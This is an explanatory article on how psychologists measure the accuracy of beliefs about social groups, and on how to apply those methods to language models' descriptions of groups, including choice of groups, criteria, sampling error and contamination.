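# How to measure whether language models describe social groups accurately

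## How psychologists test whether beliefs about groups are accurate

Stereotype accuracy is the degree to which a belief about a social group matches what the group is like. Social psychologists have measured it in people since the 1970s by asking them to estimate, for example, what share of a group finishes college or how outgoing its members are, and comparing the answers with census counts, large surveys and test results. The question of accuracy now arises for large language models too, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it about groups such as Germans, Nigerians, nurses, Republicans and the old. When someone asks a chatbot how religious Indonesians are, its answer will be off by some amount.

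Calling such an answer a belief is shorthand and implies no view about what goes on inside the model. A model's explicit beliefs are the estimates it gives when a user asks for them directly, and its implicit beliefs are those a reader can infer from its stories, translations or recommendations. The familiar bias tests check whether a model treats groups differently, not whether its beliefs about them are accurate. A model could treat all groups alike and be badly mistaken about each of them, or it could fail a bias test because its answers reflect a real difference between two groups.

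### From "false by definition" to a neutral term

In this research, a stereotype is a belief about what a group is like, whether true or false. The word has a more negative meaning in everyday use, as it did in psychology for most of the twentieth century. Walter Lippmann, the journalist who gave the word its modern sense in 1922, considered stereotypes rigid. The sociologist Richard LaPiere called them rationalizations of prejudice in 1936. Gordon Allport, whose 1954 book *The Nature of Prejudice* shaped the field, accepted that they had a "kernel of truth" but considered the rest exaggeration.

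Defining stereotypes as false beliefs creates a logical problem, which Lee Jussim, a social psychologist at Rutgers University and a persistent advocate of accuracy research, describes in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Researchers had studied almost any belief about almost any group as a stereotype. But "these two groups differ" and "these two groups do not differ" are both beliefs about groups, and they cannot both be false, so stereotypes cannot all be false. Researchers could reserve the word for false beliefs, but then they would have to check a belief against the facts before calling it a stereotype, and they had hardly ever done so.

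Psychologists were late to test whether stereotypes are accurate. In 1973, Marlene Mackie complained that her colleagues were settling the question by definition. According to Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt, in *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, the first study that properly compared lay beliefs with real figures appeared in 1978, and Clark McCauley, who co-wrote it, did nearly all the work on the subject through the 1980s. They guess that the delay was partly political, because psychologists who wanted to fight prejudice had little to gain from finding a prejudice half right.

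Many reviews have since adopted the neutral definition that Richard Ashmore and Frances Del Boca proposed in 1981, in which stereotypes are beliefs about groups. However, when Jussim and two co-authors examined eleven textbooks and scholarly books published since 2008, they found that four still defined stereotypes as inaccurate or declared them so, and only two acknowledged the evidence for accuracy. Under the neutral definition, researchers have to find out whether a stereotype is true. The definition also leaves open whether the stereotype does harm.

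### The three steps

Jussim and colleagues reduce the test to three steps. First, a researcher asks people about a belief, such as what proportion of Asian Americans they think complete college. Second, the researcher finds a criterion, which is a real-world figure to check the belief against, in this case from the US Census. Third, the researcher compares the two.

People often skip steps when testing whether a stereotype is accurate. A psychologist may show that men and women barely differ on some trait and conclude that the stereotype about it is wrong. That may be true, but nobody can know without asking people how big they think the difference is, and they may well think it is small.

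The method also works only for descriptive beliefs, such as "Most Dutch people endorse legal marijuana", which can be right or wrong. Attitudes such as "I don't like the Dutch" may matter, but they are neither accurate nor inaccurate, and the same is true of prescriptions such as "girls should wear pink". The criterion has to describe the same thing as the belief. In *What Constitutes Evidence of Stereotype Accuracy?*, Jussim objects to critics who test a claim about a population against single members of it. Whether anyone may apply a true group belief to an individual is a separate question.

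Comparing beliefs with criteria gives two measures of accuracy. Discrepancy is the believed value minus the criterion, so zero means perfect accuracy. Correspondence is the correlation between beliefs and criteria across several groups or attributes, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

Suppose the true college graduation rates of five groups are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and a student guesses 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75. Every guess is 15 points too high, but the correlation between the guesses and the true rates is a perfect 1. Now suppose the true rates are 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52 percent, and the student guesses the same five numbers in reverse order. No guess is more than 4 points off, but the correlation is −1. These artificial cases show why accuracy researchers want to know both the size of the errors and the correlation, and treat neither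 as the better measure.

### One person's belief and the average belief

Fred's estimates are a personal stereotype. If he is in a class of thirty, a researcher can also average all thirty students' guesses for each group and compare the averages with the census in the same way. Psychologists call these averages a consensual stereotype. The results differ a good deal because one student's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so the averages are nearly always closer to the truth than individual students' beliefs. Jussim, in *Stereotypes Have Been Stereotyped!*, attributes this to the "wisdom of crowds".

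A language model gives one list of estimates, which yields one correlation, just as a single person's answers do. But the model learned from text by millions of writers, whose individual errors had a chance to cancel out, so its estimates are more like an average across many people. Averaged human estimates are therefore a fairer standard for the model than a typical person's estimates, and a model that only matches a typical person is doing poorly given how much text it learned from.

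A model's estimate is only roughly like a class average, though, because training text doesn't count everyone equally. It gives more weight to people who write more and whose writing reaches the web. Developers also adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, often to discourage offensive generalizations, and this may shift its estimates in ways that averaging would not. Asking one model the same question a hundred times and averaging the answers reduces random variation between runs, but it doesn't add the opinions of a hundred people.

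### Three forms of inaccuracy

A single discrepancy shows that a belief is inaccurate, but psychologists have to look at the pattern of discrepancies across many attributes to learn how it is inaccurate. In 1993, Charles Judd and Bernadette Park proposed looking for three forms of inaccuracy, which they named stereotypic, valence and dispersion inaccuracy.

The first two depend on a careful choice of attributes. Some should fit the group's popular image and some should run against it, and within each set some should be flattering and some unflattering. Take an invented case, one person's beliefs about engineering students:

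| Attribute | Popular image | Flattering? | True share | Believed share | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good at mathematics | Fits | Yes | 70% | 80% | +10 |
| Awkward in company | Fits | No | 20% | 40% | +20 |
| Artistic | Runs against | Yes | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Careless with details | Runs against | No | 15% | 15% | 0 |

The average discrepancy is only +5, but stereotypic inaccuracy is larger. It is the average error on attributes that fit the stereotype (+15) minus the average error on those that contradict it (−5), or +20. This person therefore thinks engineers fit the stereotype considerably more than they do. A negative result would mean the person thinks engineers fit it less than they do. When the same person also judges a second group, such as art students, errors of this kind make them exaggerate or underestimate the difference between the two groups.

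Valence inaccuracy is calculated from the same four numbers, grouped by whether the attribute is flattering or unflattering. The average error is 0 on the flattering attributes and +10 on the unflattering ones, a difference of −10, so the person thinks somewhat worse of engineers than the facts warrant. Someone who dislikes a group may show this pattern without any stereotypic inaccuracy.

Dispersion inaccuracy is misjudging how much the members of a group differ from one another. A person can know exactly how many hours the average engineering student studies and still wrongly believe that nearly all of them study about that much, when some study very little and others study almost constantly. The error is the believed spread minus the real spread, so researchers can't detect it by asking only about averages.

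In practice, the measures resemble those Judd, Park and colleagues (1995) used in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism* with 46 Black and 48 white first-year students at the University of Colorado. They collected attributes by interviewing a few students from both groups, and kept 17 for which Black and white students agreed on which group the attribute was typical of and whether it was good or bad. Each participant then judged both groups. For each attribute, participants estimated what percentage of the group had it, and the difference between their estimates for typical and untypical attributes measured perceived stereotypicality. They also marked the positions of the group's average and its highest and lowest members, and the distance between the highest and lowest measured perceived dispersion.

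Judd and colleagues reported only perceptions and left the comparison with true figures for another article. From earlier work, they expected people to see the other group as more uniform than its own members do, and to like their own group better. The Black students' answers fitted both patterns, but the white students' answers fitted neither. Stereotypicality and dispersion can also vary separately, so someone may see a group as extreme without seeing it as uniform.

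### Where to draw the line

No belief about a group is exactly right, so somebody has to decide how close is close enough. Jussim and his co-workers use these bands, in which a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people spread around an average:

| Verdict | Error in a percentage | Error on a scale | Correlation with the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Up to 10 points | Up to 0.25 standard deviations | .40 or higher |
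| Partly accurate | 10 to 20 points | 0.25 to 0.50 | .25 to .40 |
| Inaccurate | More than 20 points | More than 0.50 | Below .25 |

On an intelligence test with a standard deviation of 15, an estimate of a group's average would have to fall within about 4 points of the actual average to count as accurate.

These bands are conventions, and they suit common attributes better than rare ones. If 3 percent of a group has been to prison and someone guesses 12 percent, the guess is four times too high but still counts as accurate because it is within 10 points. The same 9-point error would matter much less if the true figure were 50 percent. A researcher who applies the bands to rare attributes should also report the ratio of the guess to the true figure.

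### How accurate people turn out to be

By 2015, Jussim and his colleagues had collected more than fifty studies that met the three-step standard. The table shows the share of correlations above .30 and above .50 in studies whose criterion, such as census data or a representative survey, matched the group well.

| Beliefs about | Averaged, above .50 | Personal, above .50 | Averaged, above .30 | Personal, above .30 |
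|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties and camps | 100% | 33% | 100% | 89% |
| Occupations, college majors and other groups | 96% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Race | 95% | 18% | 95% | 47% |
| Gender | 94% | 58% | 100% | 79% |
| National character | 43% | no data | 43% | no data |

Beliefs about race and gender are very accurate when averaged across people. Jussim and colleagues put the mean correlation for these averaged beliefs in the United States and Canada at .70 or higher, compared with over .40 for one person's beliefs. According to SPSP's post, about half of all correlations for individuals' beliefs are above .50. That may hold overall, but for race the figure is 18 percent, so a random individual's beliefs about racial groups are much less reliable than the overall figure suggests.

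The discrepancies for race and gender were mostly moderate too. In studies that reported discrepancies, at least a plurality of the averaged judgments fell in the accurate band. When people were wrong, they underestimated real differences at least as often as they exaggerated them, which counts against the old idea that stereotypes are exaggerations by nature.

Alice Eagly and Judith Hall have since examined the evidence on gender in more detail. They gathered 57 studies from papers published between 1975 and 2021, according to *Gender stereotypes are often accurate but vary in magnitude* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025). In 673 direct comparisons, people correctly identified which sex was higher about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In 41 studies, Eagly and Hall could also correlate the believed differences with the actual ones across many attributes. The mean correlation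 was .77 for averaged beliefs and .54 for individuals' beliefs.

People judged the direction of a difference more accurately than its size. They underestimated the differences between men and women in cognitive abilities, occupations and academic performance, but overestimated them in personality, behaviour and social attitudes. So whether people appear to exaggerate gender differences depends on which domains a test covers.

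People's beliefs about groups are least accurate for national character. When researchers compare what people think a nation is like with how its citizens describe themselves on standard personality questionnaires, the correlation between averaged beliefs and self-descriptions is around zero. Steven Heine and co-authors found high accuracy in 2008 when they compared beliefs with behaviour instead, so the questionnaires may be at fault. This makes it hard to choose a criterion for national character. Beyond personality, the evidence from outside North America is mixed. Jussim and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which people had little idea of the values of the country's ethnic groups, and a Danish study in which people estimated very accurately how many members of 70 immigrant groups were on public assistance.

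Political stereotypes in the United States are right about which way Democrats and Republicans differ, which is why averaged beliefs get perfect scores in the table. But Americans overestimate how far apart the two parties are, typically by half a standard deviation or more, and the most extreme partisans exaggerate most. This pattern holds for morals, traits and policy positions. It is the clearest case in real data of beliefs that pass the test of correspondence but fail the test of discrepancy.

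Psychologists don't know for sure why some beliefs about groups are more accurate than others. Jussim and colleagues suggest that people with more education, intelligence and contact with a group have more accurate beliefs about it, that people who care strongly about equality tend to understate real differences, and that hostility between groups leads people to exaggerate differences. Each idea has some support. In a Canadian study, for example, people very low in authoritarianism were especially likely to underestimate ethnic differences. But all three ideas still need studies designed to test them.

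### The dispute over the record

Critics have several complaints, and the first is that the thresholds are too low. A correlation of .40 counts as accurate but leaves 84 percent of the variation unexplained. Jussim's group defends the threshold with a conversion from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, in which a correlation of .40 amounts to being right 70 percent of the time. *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes*, in Nautilus, likewise translates .50 into 75 percent. The conversion multiplies the correlation by 50 and adds 50. The result is a coarser measure than "right 70 percent of the time" suggests. It means roughly that if the groups are divided into a higher and a lower half, once by belief and once by fact, 70 percent of them land in the same half both times.

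Jussim's second defence is that psychologists don't hold their own findings to a higher standard. Fewer than 5 percent of effects in social psychology exceed .50, according to the survey of the field that SPSP's post relies on, so anyone unimpressed by a correlation of .50 in laypeople's beliefs should be unimpressed by most of the discipline. This argument is persuasive as a charge of double standards but less so as a way to judge accuracy, because the two sorts of correlation differ. A typical effect in social psychology concerns the behaviour of individuals, which is noisy. An accuracy correlation for averaged beliefs compares two sets of averages, and averaging removes most of the noise, so the correlation should be higher.

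Some textbook authors go further and doubt that anyone can say what an accurate stereotype would be, since it is unclear what share of a group's members must fit a statement for it to be true of the group. A writer for Heterodox Academy, an organization that promotes diversity of opinion in universities, replies that scientists accept imperfect conventions everywhere else, and that people who give up on measuring accuracy can no longer call any stereotype false. That reply seems right, and it is a good argument for having thresholds, but it doesn't justify these particular thresholds.

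The objection to averaging is harder to answer. People vote, hire and choose neighbours based on their own beliefs, which are less accurate than the class average. Jussim replies that the old theory was about shared beliefs. If stereotypes were false myths that a culture hands down to its members, the shared part of their beliefs should be the least accurate, but it is the most accurate.

Eagly and Hall's figures give a rough estimate of how much error averaging removes. Suppose each person's estimates equal the truth plus a shared error and a private one. If the true values have variance 1 and the shared and private errors have variances *s* and *p*, an individual's correlation with the truth is 1/√(1 + *s* + *p*). The correlation for a large crowd's average is 1/√(1 + *s*), because the private errors cancel. Correlations of .54 for individuals and .77 for crowds imply that *s* is about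 0.7 and *p* about 1.7, so averaging removes about 70 percent of the error variance and leaves the close to 30 percent that everyone shares. This is only a sketch, because both correlations are means over different studies. A model that learns from the crowd's writing would also learn the shared error, and more text from the same crowd would not remove it.

The choice of topics also limits what these studies can show, because researchers study beliefs for which a criterion exists. Official statistics cover schooling and income but not laziness or honesty. The most damaging beliefs may be the ones nobody has tested. Jussim concedes that a belief's accuracy can't be judged without a criterion, and says in SPSP's post that he would change his mind if most of the next fifty studies went against him. He points out that he has already changed his mind about national character and politics. This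 is a fair answer to anyone who suspects bad faith, but the evidence still supports claims only about the kinds of belief that researchers have tested, not about stereotypes in general.

The psychologists Bian and Cimpian raise a different objection. They distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "fewer than 1 percent of mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", from generic ones, such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus". People accept both statements, but they reject "books are paperbacks", although most books are. Whether a generic statement sounds true therefore depends only loosely on how many members of the category fit it. Yet people who hear an unfamiliar generic statement tend to assume that it holds for more than 90 percent of cases. If stereotypes are generic beliefs, then studies that ask for percentages have not tested the accuracy of stereotypes.

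They also cite an experiment by Sangeet Khemlani and co-authors on what people expect of a category member they have never met. Both kinds of belief helped predict those expectations, but generic beliefs had a 53 percent larger effect.

Jussim replies that Bian and Cimpian have no data on how many stereotypes are generic. He also doubts that people who agree with a generic statement mean it absolutely. He would happily say that Alaska is cold, for example, knowing that summer days in Juneau can reach 70 degrees Fahrenheit. Finally, he argues that if people had no sense of the statistics, their estimates would not match the census as well as they do. He is surely right about that, but his opponents grant that people may know the numbers. They claim that people do not use them much, and correlations with the census cannot show whether they do. Similarly, a language model that gives the correct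 percentage when asked directly may still describe the group inaccurately in a short story.

### Groups that the training text covers thinly

Behavioural science relies heavily on people from societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan popularized the acronym in a 2010 paper about this reliance. Research on the accuracy of beliefs about groups has little data on how well people in Africa, Asia, the Middle East or South America judge other groups, so the human benchmark for language models is largely Western. The models' training text also heavily over-represents English and a few wealthy countries.

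Jussim and colleagues predict that people's implicit stereotypes will be fairly accurate for groups in their own country, because information about those groups is everywhere, and will have little or no accuracy for people in faraway countries. The same reasoning applies to anything that learns about groups from its surroundings. For a language model, the equivalent of a faraway group is one that its training text seldom covers.

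Who writes the text may matter more than how much of it there is. Much of the English text about countries such as Chad or Laos comes from outsiders. Judd and colleagues summarize earlier research which found that people judge the attributes of their own group more accurately than those of other groups, and see other groups as less varied than those groups see themselves. A model that learned mostly from outsiders' accounts might well reproduce both errors. News from poor countries also tends to cover wars, epidemics and coups, which could make the model's estimates more negative. Residents who write in English online are more likely than their neighbours to be urban and university-educated, so even their text may describe an unrepresentative part of the country.

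However, a model's training data also includes sources that few people read, such as census tables, World Bank reports and international surveys. These cover most of the world, so a model may give Chad's literacy rate more accurately than nearly any American could. The skew should therefore do the least damage where there are published figures, and the most where a reader has to form an impression, as with temperament, manners or family life. National character, the subject on which human beliefs score lowest for accuracy, is largely a matter of impression.

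## Choosing the groups and finding the true figures

To test whether a model is less accurate about groups when its training data contains little about them, a researcher needs some groups that the data covers well, some that it covers poorly, and a true figure for each. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is hard to tell which groups are which. True figures are also hard to find, because for many of the most interesting groups the census is old, the surveys are small and the personality data come from students.

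### Groups far from the bulk of the training text

Developers keep their training data secret, but much of it comes from sources that anyone can inspect. The main one is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. English usually makes up nearly half of a month's crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), and W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7 percent of the websites whose language it knew. The simplest proxy for a group's distance from the majority is therefore the amount of web text in its language. This proxy identifies the extremes well. One multilingual corpus contains 2.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes, although tens of millions of people speak Javanese.

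The language of a text doesn't reliably show which country it came from. Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 13,000 records of language datasets in *AtlasNLP* and point out that datasets labelled "Spanish" often represent only some Spanish-speaking countries. English is even harder to place, since a page may come from Lagos, Delhi or Leeds. Web addresses help only a little. Common Crawl can assign many country endings to a region, but not generic endings such as .com and .net, which made up 55 percent of the addresses in an early 2025 crawl. Language also doesn't show whether insiders or outsiders wrote the text. Nwatu and colleagues found that for 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to judge, institutions abroad had produced most of the datasets about the country. Those are research datasets, not raw training text, but the web may well be lopsided in the same way.

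Another proxy is cultural distance, a measure of how much two populations differ in values, beliefs and practices. Researchers usually measure it from the United States, which scores 0 on a scale that could in theory reach 1, as *The “WEIRDEST” Organizations in the World?* explains. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes, with those of people in each country. GPT's answers were less similar to people's in countries at a greater cultural distance from the United States, with a correlation of −.70 between distance and similarity across 49 countries.

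Part of that correlation is built in, because cultural distance itself comes from the World Values Survey, as *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* describes. A model that answers like an American will necessarily differ most from the people who differ most from Americans. The result also concerns only the model's own answers, and a model that answers like an American could still predict exactly how Ethiopians answer.

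The United States may not be the right reference point. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), models that answered as a "typical person" gave answers that placed them among the Catholic countries of Europe on a standard map of cultural values. The developer's home country is no better, because *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models also answered more like American participants than like Chinese ones.

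A country's income is a surprisingly good proxy. In Atari and colleagues' data, GPT's resemblance to a country's people correlated .85 with the logarithm of income per person, a stronger correlation than with cultural distance. On accuracy itself, *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes a test called WorldBench, in which models made far more errors about the economic statistics of poorer countries. For beliefs about published figures, income is probably the best single proxy, but it can't distinguish groups within a country, such as Bolivian farmers and Bolivian lawyers, who are not equally visible online.

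Press freedom is a proxy for who controlled the text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. They asked models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The local-language answers favoured the government more where the press was less free. Good Authority reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

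Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matches came from a known government or news site, so counting state text by web address, as *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) does in its large collection of state media articles from open corpora, misses copies on other sites.

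Press freedom predicts which way a model will err about politics, but there is little reason to expect the same for errors about family size or diet. Press freedom is also hard to use as a predictor when many countries share a language, because an answer in Arabic could reflect the media of any of a dozen countries.

Each proxy fails in a different place, so it makes sense to choose groups on which the proxies disagree. Japan is rich and has plenty of text in its own language, but is culturally far from the United States. Nigeria is much poorer, and much of the text about it is in English. If a model describes Japanese people well and Nigerians badly, the amount of text in a country's main written language is unlikely to be the reason. The list should also include a few groups that the training text surely covers well, such as Americans and Germans. Without them, a researcher couldn't tell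 whether a 12-point error about Laotians is unusual or whether the model makes similar errors on that question even for well-covered groups. The researcher should fix the list before seeing any of the model's estimates, because afterwards it will be tempting to keep the groups with the most striking results.

### What to check the beliefs against

No criterion is perfect. *Accuracy*, a book chapter by Jussim, compares the choice to ordinary scientific validation, in which researchers have to weigh several imperfect measures. Four kinds of criterion are the most useful for groups:

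| Criterion | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Census count | Schooling, age, household size, occupation | Covers few attributes and often comes only once a decade |
| Representative survey | Religion, attitudes, habits | Relies on what people report about themselves |
| Meta-analysis (a pooled result from many studies) | Psychological differences, such as those between men and women | Inherits the samples of the original studies, often Western students |
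| Observed behaviour | Punctuality, pace of work, honesty | Usually covers few people and can have several causes |

Whatever kind of criterion is used, it has to come from data on the people the belief is about. Jussim and colleagues call a criterion sample well matched if it meets this condition and haphazard if it doesn't. For a belief about African Americans, census data are well matched and a sample of undergraduates is haphazard. But if the belief is about the white undergraduates at one university, the criterion should come from a representative sample of those undergraduates rather than the census.

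Studies of people's beliefs about groups find lower accuracy when the true figures come from haphazard samples. The share of averaged accuracy correlations above .50 drops from 96 to 50 percent for occupations, college majors and similar groups, and from 94 to 80 percent for gender. The two sets of studies may differ in other ways too, but a person who is right about a whole group will look wrong when compared with an unrepresentative sample of it.

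A haphazard sample can also make a language model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a researcher checks a model's descriptions of Kenyans against an online survey in English. The respondents will be mostly young, urban and educated, and so are the Kenyans whose writing is most likely to be in the model's training data. The descriptions could match the survey closely and still be badly wrong about Kenyans as a whole.

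### National character, where the criterion decides the verdict

*National character does not reflect mean personality trait level in 49 cultures* is one of the studies in which beliefs about national character did not match the results of personality questionnaires. It drew on ratings from 3,989 people, and in some of the questionnaires people described someone else. The beliefs were consistent, but the paper calls them "unfounded stereotypes".

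In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* (2008), Heine and his co-authors used behaviour instead. They looked for signs of conscientiousness, the trait of being organized, careful and hard-working, such as the speed of postal clerks and the accuracy of bank clocks. These signs correlated strongly with the same kind of beliefs about national character, but not with how people rated themselves or their peers.

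The criteria can give very different results for the same group. South Korea ranks second to last in self-reported conscientiousness but first in hours worked, according to a working paper by James Heckman, Tomas Jagelka and Timothy Kautz quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Conscientiousness vs. working hard* (2019).

Heine and his co-authors blame the reference-group effect, the tendency of people to rate themselves against those around them. Suppose the average person is late for one appointment in twenty in one country and one in four in another. Someone who is late one time in ten would feel unreliable in the first country and punctual in the second. If everyone judges this way, the average self-ratings in both countries will be near the middle of the scale, and the real difference will not appear in the data.

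This explanation may be wrong. *Comparability of self-reported conscientiousness across 21 countries* tested it in 2012 by asking participants to rate both themselves and imaginary people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. If Koreans applied a stricter standard than Americans, they should also have rated the same imaginary person more harshly. The study found no sign that such standards were driving the national averages. Another possible explanation is response style. In *The effect of response style on self-reported conscientiousness across 20 countries*, people in some countries were clearly more willing than others to choose the ends of a scale. A preference for answers like "somewhat" would lower a country's average, however hard its people work.

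The behavioural criteria also have problems. Mõttus, Allik and Realo point out in *An attempt to validate national mean scores of Conscientiousness* (2010) that very few people look after bank clocks, and they may not resemble their compatriots. A statistic about a small minority can even rank countries backwards. Suicide rates would do this if used to measure national happiness, because happier countries have higher rates even though unhappy people are more likely to kill themselves. The samples were also small. In Levine and Norenzayan's study of walking speed, postal speed and clocks in 31 countries, the researchers approached a minimum of eight postal clerks in each city, according to the World Database of Happiness.

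Levine and Norenzayan also found that life was faster in richer countries, so Heine's result may reflect people's assumptions about wealth. If people assume that rich countries are full of diligent workers, their beliefs will correlate with anything that tracks wealth, whether or not they know much about character.

The dispute is unsettled, but the questionnaires' defenders still have a good case. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, a later review, reports that Canadians and Americans hold nearly opposite images of their own national characters. But when people in each country rated a compatriot they knew well, the average profiles did not differ. A reference-group effect could produce the same result by hiding a real difference, although it would have to hide a large one between two neighbouring and rather similar countries.

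This dispute affects whether a language model's description counts as accurate. Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, had GPT-4 fill in a short personality questionnaire as an American or as a South Korean. The simulated South Koreans scored as less conscientious than the simulated Americans, and real respondents show the same difference. GPT-4 therefore got the direction of the difference right if the standard is questionnaire scores, but wrong if it is hours worked.

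*National character stereotypes mirror language use* found that Canadians and Americans tweet in ways that resemble their national stereotypes. A model that learns from such text could pick up the stereotype even where the personality scores show no difference. The safest course is to ask the model questions with definite answers, such as how many hours a week the average Korean employee works. If the question has to be about character, the researcher should report the result against each criterion separately.

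### Small samples and noisy measures

Even a perfectly matched criterion is an estimate. A survey average has a standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the whole group's. For a simple random sample, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If the standard deviation is 1, the standard error is 0.20 with 25 respondents and 0.10 with 100. The usual limit for calling a belief accurate is an error of 0.25, so with 25 respondents the criterion's standard error is nearly as large as the error the test is meant to detect.

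Suppose a model knows a group's true average exactly. The table shows how often it would still appear to miss the limit, purely because of who happened to be in the sample:

| Respondents | Standard error of an average | Appears more than 0.25 off | Standard error of a 50% share | Appears more than 10 points off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 21% | 10 points | 32% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1% | 5 points | 5% |
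| 400 | 0.05 | almost never | 2.5 points | almost never |

Samples this small are common in cross-national work. *Personality traits across countries* describes a well-known study of 56 countries in which many national samples had fewer than 100 people. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) checks models against a 2013 Pew survey and reports that about 100 people per country answered the relevant questions.

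Noise in the criterion can also produce the result a researcher is looking for, which is that a model is less accurate about groups that its training text covers thinly. Survey companies often cover the same groups thinly. If a study has 1,000 Germans and 25 Laotians, a model that is equally accurate about both will look worse on Laotians. Sampling error adds its own square to the average squared discrepancy, so researchers with data on many attributes can subtract it. If a model's typical (root-mean-square) error about Laotians is 0.30 and the standard error is 0.20, the corrected error is √(0.09 − 0.04), or about 0.22, which moves the model from partly accurate to accurate.

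Noise also lowers correlations. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that is real rather than random. A correlation with an imperfect criterion can't be expected to exceed the square root of the criterion's reliability. If the reliability is .64, the limit is .80, even for a model whose answers are perfectly accurate. If the true correlation is .60, the researcher will see about .48. Dividing .48 by .80 recovers the .60, provided the reliability estimate is sound.

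A correlation across countries depends on the reliability of the national averages, but papers usually report how consistently a questionnaire measures individuals. *Conscientiousness and Smoking*, for instance, reports .69 for an American sample and .66 for a Japanese one. Reliability differs for national averages because averaging over many people removes much of the random error. Suppose the true averages of a set of countries have a standard deviation of about 0.27, and individuals within each country have one of 1. With 25 respondents per country, the reliability of the averages is .64 and the correlation is capped at .80. With 100, these figures rise to about .88 and .94. Adding respondents does not remove a bias they share, such as response style, so an average can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong.

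### Online samples, translations and old figures

The cheapest way to survey people in distant countries is online, but online respondents tend to be better educated than the general population. The standard remedy is post-stratification, which reweights the sample to match the census. Suppose 20 percent of a country's adults have a degree but 70 percent of the online sample do, and that 80 percent of graduates and 40 percent of everyone else approve of divorce. The raw survey gives 68 percent approval and the reweighted one gives 48 percent. A model's estimate of 50 percent would look 18 points off before the correction and 2 points off after it.

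Reweighting makes estimates less precise. In this example, each non-graduate counts more than nine times as much as each graduate, so 100 respondents provide about as much information as 46 would in a balanced sample. Reweighting also assumes that non-graduates who answer online surveys think like those who don't, which is a strong assumption in a country where most people without a degree are rarely online. The World Values Survey relies mainly on face-to-face interviews at home, which makes it a better criterion for such countries.

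Translation can create a difference between groups or hide one. Niszczota and colleagues first gave the simulated Americans an English questionnaire and the simulated Koreans a Korean one, and the gap in conscientiousness was 1.10 standard deviations. The gap shrank to 0.18 when both groups got the English version and to 0.13 when both got the Korean one. The questionnaire's language therefore caused most of what looked like a belief about Koreans. The human survey figures for the two countries have the same weakness, because they also came from two language versions. Researchers usually have a second translator put the questions back into the original language, which catches mistranslated words but not differences in how people use a rating scale.

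The age of the human figures also matters. Those in that study came from papers published in 2003 and 2013, but GPT-4 answered in 2023. If a country's attitudes have shifted by 12 points in ten years, a model that describes current attitudes accurately will fail a test against the old survey. Naming the year in the question helps, as in "What share of Turkish adults said in 2013 that…", but the question then tests how accurately the model describes Turks in 2013, not today.

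### When the model has already read the answers

Published figures used to test a model may be in its training data, which is called contamination. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to show whether a chatbot gives users the right literacy rate for Chad, it doesn't matter that the model was trained on the World Bank's table. But a correct answer recalled from that table is poor evidence that the model would be right about a group with no published figures.

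Researchers can test whether a model has memorized a text by giving it the start of a passage and seeing whether it can finish it. Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of them. A researcher could do the same with the opening lines of a survey report. If the model completed them, that would be strong evidence of contamination. Failure would be only weak evidence against it, because a model can absorb a report's main finding without remembering its sentences. For example, GPT-4's scores for Koreans were on average 1.7 points too high on a scale from 2 to 14, so it clearly wasn't reciting the published averages, but it may still have read that Koreans score lower.

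New data are a better safeguard against memorization. PsyPost reports that *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which compares GPT models with surveys from 48 countries, added new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries, collected in local languages. A cheaper option is to use a survey's raw records to calculate unpublished figures, such as the share of widows in Peru who attend church weekly. The subgroup has to be large enough to give a usable figure. If a model does much better on published figures than on unpublished ones for the same groups, it is probably reproducing figures from its training data.

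### Official figures that carry the bias

Some official figures, such as arrest rates, may reflect the prejudice that a researcher wants to detect. Suppose two groups use illegal drugs equally often, but the police search one twice as much and arrest its members at twice the rate. A model that describes this group as using drugs twice as often would get a perfect score against the arrest figures, even though the description is false.

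It helps to choose a figure that measures what the belief is about. Arrest records are an excellent criterion for beliefs about who gets arrested but a poor one for beliefs about who breaks the law. For beliefs about lawbreaking, a researcher can also use anonymous surveys that ask people about their own offences and surveys that ask victims about the offender. All of these sources have faults, but the faults differ. People hide their crimes, and victim surveys miss drug use because it has no victim in the sense that robbery does. Mõttus and colleagues argue for using several criteria, just as researchers use many participants, because any single one may mislead.

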